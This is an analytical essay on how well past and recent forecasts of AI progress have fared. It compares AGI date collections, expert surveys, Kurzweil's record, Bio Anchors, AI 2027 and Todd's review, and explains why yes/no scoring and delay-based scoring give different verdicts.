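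Dated goals can also inform policy. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that, on the weekend OpenAI announced its research intern, Pachocki published a post on the dangers of faster progress. He hoped that companies would slow down voluntarily and called for mandatory safety rules. OpenAI's own post argued that the law should require AI companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of later AI. A legislator who believes the March 2028 date knows roughly how long there is to prepare. But it is awkward for a company to call for a slower industry while advertising its own strong progress. OpenAI answers that automated researchers could also work on safety, and that whether to go further should depend on human control and democratic choice.

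Missing a date seems to have cost these companies little money. OpenAI raised $122 billion three months after the end of the year in which Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce, and Anthropic completed a successful share sale fourteen months after Amodei's deadline for code. Investors could see revenue growing rapidly and had no need to care about either prediction. Hedges such as "we may totally fail" also help, because missing a hedged goal doesn't break a promise.

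A deadline can do harm before it passes if staff hurry or managers loosen the definition to meet it. The evidence from OpenAI is mixed. The company paused some training only weeks before its September goal, which suggests that the date did not override everything else. It later restricted its Astra models further, and their share of the computing for the analysed experiments fell by 59% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed computing, so research continued at nearly the same scale.

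The greater harm is that missed forecasts make later warnings less credible. Amodei has predicted that AI will write nearly all code and that it could soon lead a swarm of agents across the internet, and he wants governments to act on forecasts like the one about swarms. An official who remembers the code prediction as a miss will discount the swarm prediction, even if the evidence for it is better. Altman has the same problem, since his forecasts have been both too early and too late.

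## Scoring large sets of predictions

Some of Altman's forecasts were too early and others too late, so an admirer or a critic can make almost any case by choosing among them. This is harder to do with larger collections. Since 2009 researchers have gathered many AI predictions or put the same question to many experts, but their results conflict. In 2026 one scorer found that almost everyone had underestimated AI, while another judged that four out of five forecasts with known outcomes had missed, all by overestimating it.

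### Ninety-five dates and a misread column

By 2012 the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned about the risks of advanced AI, had collected 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950. Armstrong and Sotala used the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, taking the midpoint of a range or, if the prediction gave probabilities, the year by which human-level AI had even odds. When people predicted a machine somewhat below or well above human level, he kept their year unadjusted, because the collection had about as many of one kind as the other.

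The most common prediction was that AGI was roughly twenty years away, with 34 of the 95 predictions putting it 16 to 25 years from the time of writing. One cynical explanation is that such a date makes a researcher's work sound important but can't be proved wrong during their career. Another is that people expect AGI just in time to save them from dying, but the data count against that. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these gave a year within five years of the expected death.

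They also reported that experts' dates were similar to non-experts'. Experts placed AGI 16 to 25 years away in 21 of 62 predictions (34%), and non-experts did so in 13 of 33 (39%).

Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that this comparison was a mistake. The public data had no column that separated experts from other people. One column recorded how each person had arrived at a date, and 62 rows in it were labelled "expert authority". The label seems to have meant that an expert relied on intuition, or that a non-expert relied on experts. An expert who offered a model or an argument was therefore counted among the 33 "non-experts". Five people, including the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, were in both groups. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and attributed the error to a misunderstanding about the coding, adding that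 Grace could find it only because the data were public.

The study therefore doesn't support the idea that experts are no different from non-experts, though the idea could still be true. Armstrong and Sotala also thought it a bad sign that 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed the same pattern as the rest. This argument is weak too, because how far ahead people predict doesn't show whether they are correct. A prediction of "twenty years" was wrong in 1962, but the same prediction made in 2012 meant 2032, which may turn out to be about right or even late.

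### AGI researchers and everyone else

Grace's research group, AI Impacts, cut the 95 predictions to 65, according to its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. It removed duplicates, survey averages and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, and added a few that were missing. It also replaced Armstrong's midpoints with the first year in which a statement implied that human-level AI was more likely than not. Under Armstrong's rule, predictions of AI "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" could be recorded fifty years apart, though the speakers probably meant much the same thing.

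The group sorted the predictors by occupation, and Armstrong made a similar breakdown after the error came to light.

| Group | Median date, predictions since 2000 | Share of predictions 10–25 years ahead | Share more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | About 2030 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

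The dates are from AI Impacts and the percentages are from Armstrong. The medians are based on only 13 AGI researchers, 16 other AI researchers, and six people in each of the last two rows. Still, the 18-year gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers is large enough to need explaining.

AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* considers three explanations. AGI researchers may underestimate how long their own work will take (the planning fallacy). People who think AGI is near may be more likely to go into AGI research. Or AGI researchers may know something that others don't. All three would produce similar-looking graphs, so the predicted dates alone aren't enough to tell them apart. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* points out that the second could lead to earlier forecasts among AGI researchers even if everyone's judgement were equally good.

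The gap is also smaller in polls. In Müller and Bostrom's poll, the most-cited AI authors and people at the AGI conferences gave the same median year, 2040, while visitors to a conference on the philosophy of AI gave 2048, according to AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*. More generally, AI Impacts found that polls gave dates about a decade later than public statements by similar people, which would make sense if people with exciting views are more eager to publish them. Since the old record of failed AGI dates consists mostly of public statements, it probably makes past researchers look more optimistic than they were.

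### What the AGI conference expected

In March 2009 a team that included Ben Goertzel surveyed 21 people at that year's AGI conference, 17 of them active in AI research. The team asked about four milestones: passing the Turing test by conversing well enough to be taken for a person, solving problems like a third-grade pupil, doing science worthy of a Nobel Prize, and going beyond human level (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel 2010, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*). According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the median respondent gave AI a 10% chance of passing the Turing test by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075.

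Respondents agreed that superhuman AI wouldn't come before the other milestones, but they disagreed about the order of the rest. One respondent thought Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine taking the test would have to hide how clever it was.

The team also asked what would happen if AGI research received $100 billion a year, though a typing error meant that some people read $1 billion. The predicted dates moved by only a few years. Several respondents thought the money would slow progress by turning researchers into administrators, and many thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable people. Goertzel and colleagues remark that these views are probably sincere, because the respondents would have been the ones to receive the money. The answers also cast doubt on the "if funded" condition that Goertzel attaches to many of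 his own dates, since most of the experts at his conference did not think money was the main obstacle.

In 2025, fifteen years before the survey's median date for passing the Turing test, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported the results of a five-minute version. Judges conversed by text with a person and an AI model, and they picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. This doesn't quite settle the 2009 forecast, because respondents who asked which version to consider were told to think of an hour-long test. If the result does count, the median forecast was too late, even though the respondents were AGI enthusiasts.

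The survey was small and took place at a conference on AGI, which attracts people who think AGI is possible fairly soon. The organisers' follow-up two years later had the same problem, and a low response rate made it worse. AI Impacts' *AGI-11 survey* reports that nearly half of the respondents expected AGI before 2030, but only 60 people replied out of more than 200 registrations.

### Three marks for Ray Kurzweil

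Kurzweil claims that 86% of his predictions since the 1990s were right. Of 147 predictions, he counts 115 as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis repeated the 86% figure in an article and cited a Wikipedia list of the predictions. In a review of futurists' records, Luu graded that list as it stood when the article came out and judged 7% of the predictions correct.

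Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers grade the predictions in Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The volunteers found the predictions surprisingly good but Kurzweil's self-assessment very inaccurate. On that evidence, he deserves a middling mark, well below the one he gave himself.

The 12 near misses explain little of the gap between 86% and 7%, because Kurzweil would still have 78% without them. The main cause is probably how graders treat predictions that are partly right. Suppose each prediction contains three details, each with an even chance of being true. A grader who requires all three will pass 12.5% of the predictions, one who requires at least two will pass half, and one who accepts any one will pass 87.5%. These aren't Kurzweil's actual numbers, but they show how honest graders could end up as far apart as he and Luu did.

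A generous grader could give Kurzweil credit for the direction of a forecast that was wrong by his own test. In 2001 he wrote that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to human life expectancy every year, so that remaining life expectancy would no longer shrink with age. Life expectancy did keep rising in much of the world, but by 2016 he was giving 2029 as the date, having moved it back 18 years in 15 years. Luu also accuses him of rounding up his evidence. In 2001 he put the yearly gain at almost half a year, when the worldwide figure was about 0.3 years.

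Percentages like these depend as much on the difficulty of the predictions as on the forecaster. Luu gives the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, but Caplan mostly took the safe side of other people's bad bets. Luu took the futurists from a Wikipedia list to avoid choosing the worst ones, but picked the more successful predictors from memory, and admits that this may bias the comparison. Luu also treats Microsoft's early leaders more leniently than Kurzweil, praising their "uncanny accuracy" while saying that their timing was too vague to score.

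### Bio Anchors: good parts, late date

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Bio Anchors report laid out its assumptions, so other people could check each part separately, whereas Kurzweil's critics could only grade his conclusions. Cotra made five guesses at how much computation it would take to train an AGI, based on things like the capacity of the human brain, and took a weighted average. She then estimated how fast developers' effective computing power would grow through higher spending, cheaper chips and better algorithms, and projected that it would reach the required amount around the 2050s.

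Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* uses a 2025 review by John Crox to check which parts of Cotra's forecast were accurate. Her estimates of spending and of the falling price of computation were close, which was impressive because she made them before the building boom. She did not account for companies training their best models for longer. Her biggest error was expecting better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, when the actual gain was about 200%, a threefold improvement.

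A thousandfold gain in efficiency takes 26 years at 30% a year, but a little over six years at 200%.

Cotra had warned that she spent the least time on this part. Her main source tracked one old image-recognition task, on which the easy improvements had already been made, and she lowered its rate further to be cautious. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks at the frontier. The error is only weak evidence against her method, because the same model would have given a much earlier date if this one input had been correct.

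Nobody has yet shown that Cotra's forecast of the 2050s is wrong. Astral Codex Ten says the date "no longer seems plausible", but it compares the date with newer forecasts, which range from the late 2020s to the 2040s and could also be wrong. The measured growth of computing and algorithms is stronger evidence than the change in expert opinion that Cotra's model underestimated the pace of progress.

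### AI 2027 grades itself

AI 2027 is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over coding at the start of 2027 and superintelligence follows within the year. It includes many numerical predictions so that they could be checked later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) scores each one by how fast progress was relative to the scenario. If something predicted to take two months took four, progress was at half the predicted speed.

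In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65%. The parts varied a great deal:

- OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario.
- The scenario had the leading AI company worth $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI got there in October, so that part ran at about a third of the predicted pace.
- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, the scenario expected scores to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5%.

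Combining the results takes judgement. Averaging by category put progress at 58–66% of the expected pace, while averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred averaging by category, which made their scenario look worse. They had also published a graph with an error in it. The length of coding tasks that AI can do was growing at 66% of the expected pace when measured against the curve they drew, but at 104% when measured against the curve their model should have produced.

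At 65% of the scenario's speed, the step from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The forecasters' model, which allowed for slower growth in computing and staff, put it between mid-2028 and mid-2030. By July 2026, more data had raised the measured pace to about 75%. The same simple calculation would then put the step between roughly August 2027 and the end of 2028.

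Their expectations moved much further than that. In February Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, their group, the AI Futures Project, said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Its forecasters gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up one laboratory's research. They also considered the scenario's score, but it played a smaller part. Their 2027 forecast is useful partly because it can be checked soon.

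### A survey that aged in eighteen months

AI Impacts runs the largest series of surveys of AI researchers. For the round of December 2024, it sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading venues, and got 2,052 replies, or about 10%. It analysed 1,580 of them. By the time it published the results in September 2026, the answers were more than 18 months old. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report in the Hungarian press, gives the median year for even odds of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people:

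| Survey year | Median year |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 2042 |

The expected wait fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years. In the 2023 survey, the gap between the forecasts for automating every task and automating every occupation was 69 years. In 2024 it was still 56 years, with a forecast of 2098 for every occupation. The people who ran the survey can't fully explain the size of the gap. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* proposes combining the two questions and giving a range instead of a single median. The combined forecast is a 20% chance that full automation is feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This range reflects the respondents' uncertainty better, but it is too wide to be useful for planning.

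Researchers at the leading laboratories are probably under-represented, because those laboratories now publish less in the venues that AI Impacts used. Sarma and colleagues mention a possible bias in the other direction, since a sample of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about the field.

One of the questions now has an answer. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), which reported the 2023 round, argued that researchers' familiarity with the technology puts them in a good position to make educated guesses. In the 2024 round, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054, 29 years after the survey. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, on 8 September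 2026, 21 months after the survey, and that as many as 10,000 AI agents had worked on it.

Some experts partly anticipated this. Sarma and colleagues report that in another survey from 2025, a quarter of the experts put the chance of AI solving such a problem by 2040 at 81%, while another quarter put it at only 30%. Using the median alone would have hidden the first group, whose forecasts turned out to be much closer.

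### Too slow and too fast at once

The widest recent comparison of forecasters, Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), covers the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Things they said would happen in six months tended to happen in six to eighteen.

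Most of the numbers come from a forecasting panel that Todd joined in August 2025. Todd made a bolder prediction than most, that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) recalls that when the benchmark launched, people expected it to be safe for years, with AI scoring no more than 5%. Most panellists expected AI to manage three-hour coding tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined yearly revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion by July.

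Todd gives two reasons for having forecast too little progress. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. Todd also misjudged how test scores rise. When AI improves steadily, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who expects 10% to become 12% expects much too little.

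Some predictions overestimated AI. Todd's median for frontier companies' revenue at the end of 2026, $225 billion, may prove too high. Most panellists correctly predicted that large effects on growth and jobs would not show up yet. The review is one writer's account of a year and a half, and Todd interprets company leaders' predictions more loosely than the panel's numbers. Naam's figures from inside OpenAI show real work tasks lengthening more slowly than benchmark tasks, which suggests that a list heavy with benchmarks will exaggerate how much people underestimated AI.

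The AI Forecast Ledger appears to contradict all this. Of the 12 forecasts on its scorecard in August 2026, five had come due and four of those had missed. Two AI models independently check each verdict against the published evidence, and the verdicts are fair for the misses described in the previous section.

The two scorecards disagree partly because the Ledger records whether something happened by its deadline, while Todd measures how far off the predicted date was and in which direction. A yes/no test only penalizes predictions that were too early, because anything that happens before its predicted date counts as a success. The table applies both tests to four forecasts and treats a survey median as a prediction that something will happen by that year.

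| Forecast | Made | Due | Happened | Yes/no at the deadline | Actual wait compared with forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A computer becomes chess champion (Simon) | 1957 | 1967 | 1997 | Miss | About 4 times as long |
| Leading AI company worth $500 billion (AI 2027) | April 2025 | June 2025 | October 2025 | Miss | 3 times as long |
| AI smarter than any single human (Musk) | March 2024 | End of 2025 | Not by December 2026 | Miss | At least 1.6 times as long, and growing |
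| AI solves a famous problem in mathematics (surveyed researchers) | December 2024 | 2054 | September 2026 | Hit | 6% as long |

Only the researchers' prediction counts as a hit, although their date was off by about 28 years. AI 2027 shows the same effect on a larger scale. If everything in the scenario had happened at 75% of the predicted speed, a yes/no grader would have marked every dated event as missed. But Todd counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts of the period.

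Scores also depend on which forecasts are included. The Ledger records what it calls the loudest public predictions, and people who make loud predictions tend to give early dates. Members of Todd's panel answered questions that someone else had written, so they could not pick the exciting ones.

Neither test is right for every purpose. An investor who needs a product to exist by a contract date should care whether the prediction came true on time. A government preparing for a technology should care about the size and direction of the error, since a technology that arrives 28 years earlier than predicted could do more harm than a false alarm lasting a year. Measuring delay also can't give a final score to a prediction that never comes true. The error in Musk's forecast grows every month until an AI meets it, and will keep growing if none ever does.

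### What changed

For decades, predicted dates for AGI passed without its arrival, whereas most forecasters now turn out to have underestimated the pace of progress. Some of that contrast arises because the forecasts had different targets. The old failures were mostly dates for human-level machines, while the recent forecasts that proved too slow were about test scores, revenue and single achievements. AGI on a demanding definition hasn't arrived, so no forecast of it has yet been shown to be too late. The surveyed median moved from 2061 to 2042 because researchers changed their minds, which doesn't show that the earlier date was wrong.

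Forecasts of particular achievements do seem to have changed, though. A computer took four times as long to become chess champion as Simon predicted, and in 2016 Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to beat radiologists within five years. Forecasts of this sort are now often too late instead of too early.

Better methods may explain part of it. Forecasters can now extend measured trends in test scores, task length and computing, which Simon could not. But extending trends doesn't guarantee accuracy. Kurzweil did it for everything from chips to lifespans and scored poorly on Luu's count. Cotra's forecast, also based on trends, was probably too late, and the cautious people on Todd's panel underestimated the pace of progress because they trusted the older trend over the newer one. The new trends do reveal errors sooner. Todd reports correcting both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecasting better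 afterwards, while Kurzweil kept using the same method on life expectancy for 15 years.

Luck is harder to rule out than the length of Todd's list suggests. Scores on mathematics and coding tests, the length of tasks and companies' revenue all rose together, largely because of the same new models and spending, so a forecaster who underestimated the effect of these would miss on almost every question. Suppose that in early 2025 the faster trend had an even chance of lasting. Someone who forecast a pace between the faster and slower trends would have been wrong in the same direction on nearly every question, too slow if the faster trend lasted and too fast if it didn't. The 18 months of results would then be weak evidence of skill, because nearly all the errors would depend on one event with even odds. Luck is a poor excuse for the mathematics forecast, however, because the survey's median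 was 2054 and even Todd, who was bolder than most, gave only a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027.

The conference attendees surveyed in 2009 may be lucky in another way, because their dates could look good even though most of them were wrong about how AI would get there. AI seems likely to pass an hour-long Turing test well before 2040, which would fit the AGI community's expectation that it would happen this century. But most respondents expected it to come from combining many approaches, and thought that $100 billion a year would make little difference. Progress has come largely from very big neural networks and spending on that scale.

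Selective memory of famous mistakes like Simon's may also exaggerate the contrast. One way to correct for this is to compare polls with polls. In Michie's 1972 poll of computer scientists, who weren't chosen for being outspoken, about 59% expected a computer to have adult human intelligence within 50 years, so most of them were too early. Researchers polled in 2024 made predictions about mathematics that were far too late. The polls asked about different achievements, but the shift from too early to too late appears among ordinary researchers as well as famous ones, so selective memory probably doesn't fully explain it.

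Public forecasts by famous people have changed much less. They were mostly too early in the 1960s and, according to the Ledger, still are, though often by less. Company leaders may have done well in Todd's review because they can see what is happening inside their laboratories and can spend billions to make a forecast come true. But anyone who always says "in a year or two" will be badly wrong for decades and then, when progress speeds up, only slightly wrong. To tell these explanations apart, a scorer would need the same leaders' forecasts from slower years, including those nobody quotes.

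Todd's review names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who foresaw AI's success in mathematics. Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Schmidt was right, but many prominent people made bold forecasts that year, and a few were bound to come true. One success is therefore weak evidence that he is a good forecaster. His other predictions from the same year would be a better test.
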